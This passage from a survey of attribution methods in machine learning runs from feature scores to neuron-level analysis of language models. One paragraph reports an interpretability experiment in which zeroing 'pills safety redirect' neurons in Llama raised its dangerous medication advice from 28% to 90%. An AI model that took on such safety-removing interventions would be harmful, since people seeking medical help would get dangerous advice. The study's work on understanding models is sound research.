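Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when methods give different answers for the same prediction. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and used the answers to define measures, such as the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common, and whether those features have the same rank and the same sign. They then applied the measures to six methods and four tasks, by Sarpong and Commey's count. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners mostly resolved the disagreements using rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

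The choice of measure affects how serious a disagreement looks. In the toy model, occlusion and the Shapley value give x₃ exactly the same score but disagree on whether "dreadful" mattered at all. Occlusion and basic LRP agree perfectly, but both miss the redundant pair. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, especially between methods that share a formula.

In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) assume that only one faithful set of scores exists, so they infer from such differences that some methods must be unfaithful. The Lorenz experiment by Higgs and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption, because even scores computed from the exact equations disagreed when they measured different quantities. A disagreement suggests an error only if the two methods use the same output, baseline and definition of importance.

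### Can people use the scores?

Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment suggested that explanations help people notice a bad classifier, but later studies with stricter controls were less encouraging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict a model's answers before and after studying its explanations. This isolates the effect of the explanations better than asking whether people like them. They tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict answers for tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

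Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, showed people maps from working and defective image classifiers and asked whether they would recommend each classifier. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps and relied on the predicted labels instead. In the same paper, several methods did reveal a classifier that had learned to use the background. A map can therefore contain evidence of a fault that its user misses, particularly when the predicted label looks right.

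*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported a more favourable result. People rewrote text until a language model meant to detect descriptions of injuries missed one. A tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements helped them find such failures. The study can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the suggestions. A wrong score does little harm in this task, because people can immediately check each edit by running the classifier again.

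### Where the designs agree and where they clash

The experiments don't produce one ranking of methods, as a comparison of four of them makes plain.

| Method | Scrambled weights or labels | Remove and retrain | Other removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes with random weights | Worse than random | Beats gradients and integrated gradients in Binder and colleagues' test with blurred patches |
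| Integrated gradients | Passes if the scores keep their signs | Worse than random | Best general-purpose method for Hesse and colleagues, with a uniform baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, when applied to plain gradients | Worse than random | Improves integrated gradients in ROAD, but worsens them for Hesse and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Among the best in the 2021 test that also smoothed its own maps | Does well for Hesse and colleagues |

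Grad-CAM did well in all of these experiments, though its coarse, smooth maps probably helped it in ROAR, which favors large connected areas. The experiments also showed that a map's convincing appearance is poor evidence of its accuracy. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines whether or not the network has learned anything, and SmoothGrad's cleaner maps were no more accurate in ROAR.

The two tests give conflicting results for guided backpropagation because they vary different things. Scrambling the weights tests whether the map changes when the model does. Removing patches of the image tests whether the map finds the regions that matter to the model at hand. In ordinary photographs, the outline of the main object is often a good guess at those regions for any competent classifier, so an edge detector could do quite well on the patch-removal test without using the model. The weight-scrambling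 test matters more for debugging, where the model may not be competent.

Experiments also disagree about whether to keep the sign of each score. When researchers compute a map once and then delete more and more of the picture, absolute scores do better than signed ones. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after each deletion, the signed versions of gradient × input and integrated gradients did better. They suggest that the sign matters most for small changes to the image, and the size of the score matters more once much of the picture is gone. A map that correctly predicts the effect of covering one patch may therefore be poor at predicting the effect of covering half the image.

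## 2020 onward: Theorems on what the scores can show

The experiments had to grade importance maps without knowing the correct one. From 2020 onward, several groups studied what a user who sees only the scores can conclude about the model. Answering this question doesn't require a correct map, and a proof can answer it for a whole class of models.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved the central result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, first released as a preprint in 2022. It concerns yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's output for a loan applicant. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, scores from a complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at answering these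 questions.

The proof applies these two properties to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

For such a model, integrated gradients and interventional SHAP assign feature j a score equal to the change in its own function, fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). If the baseline is a distribution instead of a single point, SHAP subtracts the average of fⱼ over that distribution.

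Suppose the applicant has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the baseline is zero for both, and the model adds x₂ to one of three functions of x₁.

| Function of x₁ | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Score of x₁ | Value at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(x₁, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(x₁, 3 − x₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

All three models give the applicant an output of 2 and scores of (1, 1). But a small increase in x₁ raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

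The general proof works the same way under two assumptions. The class must contain models that can behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks can. The baseline, or enough of the baseline distribution, must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Given any scores and any behaviour near x, the proof gives each fⱼ that behaviour inside the neighbourhood and chooses its values outside so that its average over the baseline equals fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the chosen score. A function made of a few straight pieces is enough for this.

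Every set of scores is therefore compatible with both answers. Suppose a user who sees a given set of scores follows a rule of answering "the output rises" with probability p. The user is right with probability p for the model whose output rises and 1 − p for the model whose output falls. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin. The same argument applies to determining whether a feature has any effect near the input, and to recourse, which means finding a change that would turn a rejection into an approval.

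The theorem concerns what users can't infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Surveys often describe it differently. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once.

### What the theorem leaves untouched

The scores in the table correctly measure how much x₁ moved the output from the baseline, which is the number an analyst wants when explaining why a forecast differs from last quarter's. The theorem is about a different question, so it is not a reason to avoid using the scores for this purpose.

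The theorem is also about the worst case. If the user knows that the model is linear, the score is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), and the user can work out the sign of the slope from it whenever xⱼ differs from its baseline. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The slopes of the three functions at 2 are ½, 0 and −1, so the user can distinguish them by their gradients, although a slope at one point is little help in predicting the effect of large changes.

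Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state the question precisely and then query the model. To find out what happens if x₁ goes from 2 to 2.2, a user can run the model at both values. Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more runs, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sampling, shows how many are enough. With 18,445 random points, a user can estimate the share of the neighbourhood in which the output is higher to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Estimating it to within ten percentage points takes 185 random points. Neither number depends on how many features there are.

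Sampling can still miss rare behaviour. If the output collapses in one thousandth of the neighbourhood, a user must sample about 3,000 points for a 95% chance of hitting that region at least once.

### One linear model for each neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) traced disagreements between methods to the different neighbourhoods they describe around the input. They showed that eight methods all fit a linear model g to the original model f near the input, by minimising the average loss over randomly altered copies of it. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether g has to match f's output or its slope.

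| Method | Altered inputs | g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slope |
| C-LIME, a continuous form of LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Output |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | x with features switched off, weighted differently by each method | Output |

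Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least D.

For the film-review model, with each word either present or absent, D is 0.25 if we measure the absolute error, because no linear function can match an "or" more closely. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) corresponds to g = 1 + 0.5·x₃, which is exact for small changes but wrong by 1 when both "dreadful" and "awful" are missing. The Shapley values correspond to g = 0.5·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which is exact for the full review and the baseline but wrong by 0.5 when only one of the two words is missing.

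Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction. Which methods did best depended partly on how they altered the features. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

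Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by checking whether it returns the weights of f when f is itself linear. For continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return wᵢxᵢ, so Han and colleagues recommend against using them on continuous data without modification. This recommendation assumes that the user wants sensitivities, since wᵢxᵢ is the right answer for someone who wants contributions.

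Their other objection to switching features off is harder to dismiss. If f(x) = sin(πx) and x = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is left on or switched off by setting x to 0. No method that only switches the feature on and off can detect that f depends on it, although the slope of f at x = 1 is −π.

### Objections to Shapley values

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued that neither way of filling in absent features is satisfactory. Interventional averages run the model on impossible inputs. For instance, if an engineer adds a column x₃ = x₁·x₂, almost every filled-in input breaks that equation. Conditional averages avoid this, but the scores then depend on which columns count as separate features.

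Suppose a model approves a loan only if income is high (A) and there has been no default (B). Each condition holds independently for half of all applicants. For an applicant who meets both, the conditional Shapley values are 0.375 each. If we add a column C that always equals B, the model's decisions stay the same, but the scores become 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C. B and C together get 0.333, less than B had alone. This is because A gets more credit when it is added after B or C, which happens in two thirds of the possible orders, whereas A came after B in only half of them before. If B were a protected attribute and C a harmless-looking proxy for it, audits with and without C would give B different scores for the same decisions.

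Kumar and colleagues also report replies to these points. Merrick and Taly defend interventional values because these values never credit a feature that the model ignores. Adler and others think indirect influence is worth measuring because it can reveal a proxy for a protected attribute. Frye and others would use causal knowledge to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy caused by B gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B would then keep the scores they had without the copy. That doesn't hold in the loan example if the three remaining orders count equally, because A still gets 0.417 and B gets 0.333. Their main reservation about this approach is that the scores become sensitive to how much the analyst knows about causes.

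Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with sufficient groups of features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient group, and irrelevant otherwise. In one of their examples, a switch with three binary features outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1, and x₃ if x₁ = 0. If absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are as follows.

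| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient groups | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x₁, x₂} | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

For the first input, x₃ is irrelevant but has a nonzero score, and for the second, x₁ is relevant but has a score of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones, and that such functions exist for any number of binary features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes these problems to averaging over all sets of features. Every coalition of players is acceptable in a game, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction.

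The nonzero score for x₃ comes from sets that leave x₁ unknown, where learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output. The score of 0.125 is therefore correct as an average effect, but a user would be wrong to take it to mean that x₃ helped settle this prediction. The zero for x₁ is also an average. Adding x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 if only x₂ is known and lowers it by 0.25 if only x₃ is known. These examples show that Shapley values do not measure relevance, but they are no objection to using Shapley values to divide a total.

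Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring features by listing all the minimal sufficient groups, which is slow for complex models. They also found that the SHAP software's rankings almost never matched those from exact Shapley values, which is a problem even for users who accept Shapley values as the definition of importance.

Defenders of the Shapley value usually start from its axioms. Deng and colleagues see the proof that it alone satisfies them as strong support for its faithfulness. Kumar and colleagues answer that this uniqueness depends on accepting symmetry, dummy and additivity together, since for any two of these axioms, another rule satisfies both but not the third.

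According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP all credit suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the same noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second gets a nonzero score. That score is faithful, because the model does use the second sensor, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude from it that the second sensor by itself carries information about the signal.

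### When the scores do narrow things down

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out which assumptions make explanations useful. They represent what the user already knows as a class of possible models. The prediction at an input x rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining class, which measures how well the best function in the class can fit random labels of +1 and −1.

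By this standard, the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs. Someone could bend any such function in a tiny region around x to give it the required slope, without changing its values at the sampled points. SHAP needs a different argument because it averages the model over much of the input space. Interventional SHAP values at x depend only on the model's overall average and on its values at points that share at least one coordinate with x. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled point in a leaf so small that it contains no point sharing a coordinate with x, so SHAP is not informative for such trees.

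The explanations become informative under stronger assumptions. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, provided the complexity is measured on enough points. The gradient is informative if the slope is bounded and can't change too quickly. For example, if the slope at x is 0.5 and changes by at most 0.2 per unit, raising the feature by 1 raises the output by 0.4 to 0.6. A developer can also supply the missing assumption by including with the explanation a guaranteed limit on how much the gradient varies within a stated distance of x.

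Günther and colleagues go further than their proofs when they conclude that, without such assurances, current local explanations are meaningless for auditing and regulation. SHAP also fails their test for sums of deep trees, one per feature, although they note that each score for such a model is exactly the feature's own term minus that term's average. An applicant may want that number even if it reveals little about how the model treats anyone else.

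Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, with 305 theorems checked in the proof language Lean. When features are collinear (carry nearly the same information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if "dreadful" and "awful" always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and another a model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking then changes from run to run, and either word is equally likely to rank higher. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This steadies the ranking, but the average no longer describes any one model, such as the one a bank has deployed.

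### Reporting the choices

Other recent work catalogues the assumptions behind the methods. Deng and colleagues sort them into seven families and give each a common formula, so that differences within a family come down to particular terms, such as the baseline or the weights on subsets. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report local scores. It rests on five choices:

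- the value function, which defines what the model's output is when some features are absent;
- the reference, or baseline;
- the path from the baseline to the input;
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME;
- the conservation rule, which determines what a method such as LRP passes backward through the network.

Which choices apply depends on the method. A study using integrated gradients would report the baseline and the path, while one using Kernel SHAP would report how it filled in absent features and from which data. With these details, a reader can tell whether two studies have conflicting results about a model or made different comparisons. The details would not help the loan applicant, though, because the same choices would produce the same scores for all three models in the first table.

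## 2018 onward: Scores for neurons and other internal units

Income had the same score in all three loan models, although each model responded differently to a small raise. Scores for internal units describe what happens between the input and the output, which scores for inputs leave out. For example, they can show which neurons carried a word's effect to the output, which helps in repairing a fault or checking whether a model reached an answer in steps.

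The methods for scoring input features work for neurons almost unchanged, because the part of the network above a hidden layer is itself a function of that layer's activations. We can differentiate that function, or replace one of its inputs and rerun it. Choosing a baseline is harder, because it is less obvious what value a neuron should take when it is "absent" than what an empty review looks like.

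### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divided integrated gradients among the neurons of a layer. If the whole signal passes through a layer with neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, the chain rule splits the derivative inside the integral into one term per neuron:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂yⱼ)·(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ).

Keeping only the term for neuron j gives the part of feature i's score that flows through that neuron. The neuron's conductance is the sum of these parts over all features:

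Cond(yⱼ) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂yⱼ)·(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

The conductances of a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), because they are the same total sorted by neuron instead of by feature.

In this form, the calculation needs the derivative of each neuron with respect to each input, and it was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. As α increases, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ over all features is simply the rate at which the neuron's activation changes. Therefore

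Cond(yⱼ) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂yⱼ)·(dyⱼ/dα) dα.

A program can run the model at a series of points between the baseline and the input, multiply the derivative at each point by the change in activation since the previous point, and add up the products.

In the toy film-review model, f = 1 − h + 0.5·x₃ and h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The neuron h falls from 1 to 0 as α goes from 0 to ½ and then stays at 0, while ∂f/∂h is −1 throughout. Its conductance is therefore (−1)·(0 − 1) = 1, half from "dreadful" and half from "awful". The milder complaint, x₃, bypasses h and accounts for the remaining 0.5 of the increase in f.

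### The reference activation

Gradient × activation, the hidden-layer version of gradient × input, gives h a score of 0·(−1) = 0. The scores differ because each method measures from a different value.

| Method | Reference value for h | Score of h |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 1, its value on the baseline input | 1 |
| Ablation to the baseline value | 1, its value on the baseline input | 1 |

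The neuron h fires unless the review contains a harsh word, so it contributes to this prediction by being off. Setting it to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0, but setting it to 1 lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5. A method that compares each neuron with a baseline of zero will miss every neuron that contributes by being off.

The choice of reference also affects tests of the scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters (channels) of an image classifier one at a time and compared the drop in the class score with four measures of importance. The correlation with the drop was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the plain activation. They consider gradient × activation's lead an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative. Switching a filter off also sets it to zero, which gradient × activation uses as its reference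 and conductance does not.

Conductance was better than gradient × activation at finding filters that identify a class. Simple classifiers averaged 69% accuracy with five filters selected by conductance and 57% with five selected by gradient × activation. On average, switching off 3.7 of the highest-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted label.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran an ablation test that suits conductance better. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons together to their values on the baseline image, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer of a digit classifier, conductance was no more accurate than multiplying the gradient by the change from the baseline. DeepLIFT's average error was 43% lower, and it ran about 37 times as fast. They still recommend against the simple gradient method in most cases, because it fails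 when neurons saturate.

### Knowledge neurons

In language models, this line of work became well known through the search for stored facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored the neurons in its feed-forward layers. They raise one neuron from 0 to its actual value w in 20 steps and integrate the derivative of P, the probability of the correct answer:

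score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα.

This method changes only one neuron, so the exact integral equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in probability from ablating that neuron (setting it to zero). Conductance instead changes the input, and all the neurons change with it.

High-scoring neurons may respond to a prompt's wording instead of the fact it expresses. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several differently worded prompts for each fact and kept those that scored high on most of the prompts, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect.

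The scores found neurons that matter, but the term "knowledge neuron" suggests more than the experiment established. With those neurons turned off, the correct answer kept about 70% of its probability, so the rest of the network could still produce it. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Some of the neurons may therefore represent "is the capital of" more than Dublin. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) later used the activity of such neurons as a sign that a model was recalling a fact during a longer chain of reasoning. This assumes that the same neurons express a fact in every context, which scores from a few short prompts cannot show.

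### One backward pass for every neuron

Integrating requires many passes for each prompt, which takes a lot of compute in a model with billions of parameters. Many researchers therefore use gradient × activation, h·∂P/∂h, which estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero and needs only one backward pass for all neurons.

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it on seven language models and seven tasks. For each task, they averaged the scores over training questions and set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered accuracy on PIQA, a common-sense test with two options per question, from 78.8% to 0%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 72.6%.

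The comparison with random neurons shows that the scores identify influential ones. However, guessing would get 50% on PIQA, so a model with 0% accuracy has probably stopped giving usable answers. In both Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons for one task brought accuracy on nearly all seven tasks close to zero. In three other models, including Gemma-3-12B, the damage was mostly limited to the task used to compute the scores.

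### Attribution patching

A unit's activation on a second prompt is often a better reference than zero. For example, the first prompt might be a question about which country Barcelona is in, and the second the same question about Beijing. Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one unit's activation with its value from the second, and records how the output changes. A large change means the unit carries information about the city.

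This requires a separate run for each unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. If a unit has activation a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and L is the output of interest, then to first order

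L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

Running the model once on each prompt gives a and a′ for every unit, and one backward pass on the first prompt gives every derivative. If a′ is zero, the formula is gradient × activation with the sign reversed.

The estimate can fail when a unit feeds into a function that has levelled off. In the toy model, let the second prompt be a review without any of the three words. For h, the estimate is (1 − 0)·(−1) = −1, which is exactly right. For the neuron's summed input, u = 1 − x₁ − x₂, the estimate is 0 because the ReLU is flat at u = −1, but replacing u with its value from the second prompt, which is 1, lowers the output by 1. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function for this reason.

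Attention has the same problem. When only one token's key changes, its attention weight follows the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures how well the key matches the query. At s = 6 the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If patching lowers s to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, but the linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.02.

A gradient-based estimate can also be far off when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this in Pythia-12B, including one whose direct effect was 12.2 times its total effect.

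### Repairs

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, deals with both faults. It recomputes the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. This takes less compute than two additional runs of the model. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer to reveal cancellation, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 in the example would expose the 10.

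AtP* focuses mainly on important units that the estimate misses. If the estimate ranks an unimportant unit too highly, actually patching that unit will reveal the mistake, but nobody checks the units at the bottom of the list. AtP* therefore also includes a statistical test that patches random groups of low-ranked units to bound how large a missed effect could be.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address saturation with an idea from integrated gradients. They average the derivative over five points between the two prompts. In the toy model, the ReLU is on at two of the five points, so the estimate for u becomes −0.8 instead of 0. They score the connections between components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the same average for single components.

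To test the scores, Hanna and colleagues kept a small set of connections, called a circuit, and replaced all the others with their values from the second prompt. Across six tasks, circuits found with the averaged derivative preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those found with the single derivative. Circuits based on real patching sometimes did even better. They also found that overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for running the circuit, because a circuit can share most of its components with the known one and still fail to reproduce the behaviour.

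*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a coefficient from LRP. The paper tests this method on 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another, where the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This was the most striking case, and the improvement was generally smaller for attention outputs. RelP needs no additional passes, but its coefficients come from the first prompt alone, so it would still give u a score of 0 in the toy model.

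Zhang, Zheng and Wang (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026) leave the gradient as it is and study the errors in its estimates. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and most errors had the same sign. Their method actually patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

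With 256 real measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same time went only to patching the largest estimates. In a test of factual recall, which estimated a component's average effect over many prompts of one task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues add that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because components can interact.

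### Learned features and their error terms

A neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, so knowing that it mattered may not tell us what the model used. Researchers therefore also score learned features. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activation vector a as a sum of fixed directions:

a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + ε.

Here dₖ is the direction of learned feature k, and zₖ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most features. The error term ε is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. By the chain rule, the derivative of L with respect to zₖ is dₖ·∂L/∂a, so attribution patching gives the feature a score of

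(z′ₖ − zₖ) · dₖ·∂L/∂a.

The error term gets the score (ε′ − ε)·∂L/∂a, and the feature scores and this error score add up to the score of the whole layer. If a layer scores 1 and its features account for 0.7, the other 0.3 passes through a part of the layer that the features don't describe. Dropping the error term would hide this gap, and the scores would describe the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the layer.

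Learned features may not always be worth the extra step. In experiments on subject–verb agreement, Aryaman Arora and others found that circuits of ordinary neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features, so some of the most recent work has gone back to using neurons.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph scores both the units and the links between them for a single prompt. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built such graphs from the features of transcoders, networks trained to approximate what a feed-forward layer computes. The graphs also include error nodes, which represent the part of the layer's output that the transcoder does not reproduce.

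To score the links, these methods hold the attention weights and other nonlinear factors fixed at their values on the prompt, so each unit's input is a sum of contributions from earlier units. The strength of a link is the earlier unit's activation times the derivative of the later unit with respect to it, which means that link scores also use zero activation as the reference. A second prompt would be a better reference, but it has to line up with the first, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and most text has no natural counterpart.

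This leaves silent units out of the graph. A graph of the toy model on the full review would link the milder complaint to the output but contain no path from "dreadful" or "awful", because h is off. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing units and rerunning the actual model.

The best-known example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Graphs from Anthropic's models and from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the model first recalls Texas and then Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested this on Llama by setting groups of neurons to zero. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group related to Dallas and Texas lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group that promotes capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Both results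 fit the two-step account, although removing most of the other groups had little effect on the answer.

### Describing graphs automatically

Until recently, a person had to sort the units of a graph into groups and name them. ADAG automates the process in four steps:

1. Use RelP to build graphs for a set of prompts, keeping the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold.
2. Record two profiles for each neuron on each prompt: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much it contributed to each likely output.
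3. Group neurons whose profiles are similar in both respects.
4. Have a language model propose descriptions of each group, and keep the one from which a second model best predicts the group's profile.

For the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's. The average correlation between predicted and actual input profiles was 0.77 for the automatic descriptions and 0.78 for the expert's. For output profiles, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65, respectively. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because ADAG could choose the best of 20 attempts.

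Another experiment used ADAG on a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous advice about medication. Llama gave such advice in 28% of its responses. Setting the activations of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

These two groups behaved as their scores suggested. Over many variants of the prompt, dangerous advice was less common when the first group scored high and more common when the second did. But predicting a group's effect from this kind of correlation gave the wrong answer for the other three groups that the paper lists. One of them, labelled "medication safety deflection", scored higher on the safer variants, so both its label and the correlation suggested that removing it would make the model less safe. When it was removed, dangerous advice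 disappeared entirely.

### Switching units off or keeping only them

Even an intervention can mislead if it has no control. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used LRP scores to look for neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in Llama 2. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%. But switching off the Chinese set lowered accuracy on a Chinese test from 34.7% to 33.1%, and switching off random neurons lowered it further, to 31.7%. Le and Li write that their method beats random selection in every setting, but their Chinese results contradict this.

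The most thorough test so far comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron by the size of

h · ∂log p/∂h,

where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They recorded the top five neurons in each layer and looked for "communities", groups of neurons that appeared together in these lists unusually often. Each community then had to pass three tests on new prompts:

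- Switching off the community must change the prediction substantially.
- Keeping only the community, and switching off the other neurons in the same layers, must leave the prediction nearly the same.
- Switching off the layers' neurons, including the community, must change the prediction substantially.

The first test switches off the neurons in the community, and the second keeps them on while switching off the others. The third is needed because any group would pass the second in layers that don't matter to the prompt. The second and third tests also keep on a few neurons that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. All the tests measure change by the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

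One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Switching off these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and another four that are always active, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053.

When Shilov and colleagues removed the six neurons one at a time, with the rest of the layers already off, none of the removals changed the prediction much. The neurons are redundant in the same way as "dreadful" and "awful", so single ablations would have given each a score near zero. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

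Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search with eight scoring rules, using a million prompts for each. They measured the share of about 850,000 test prompts on which some community passed all three tests in at least one layer.

| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
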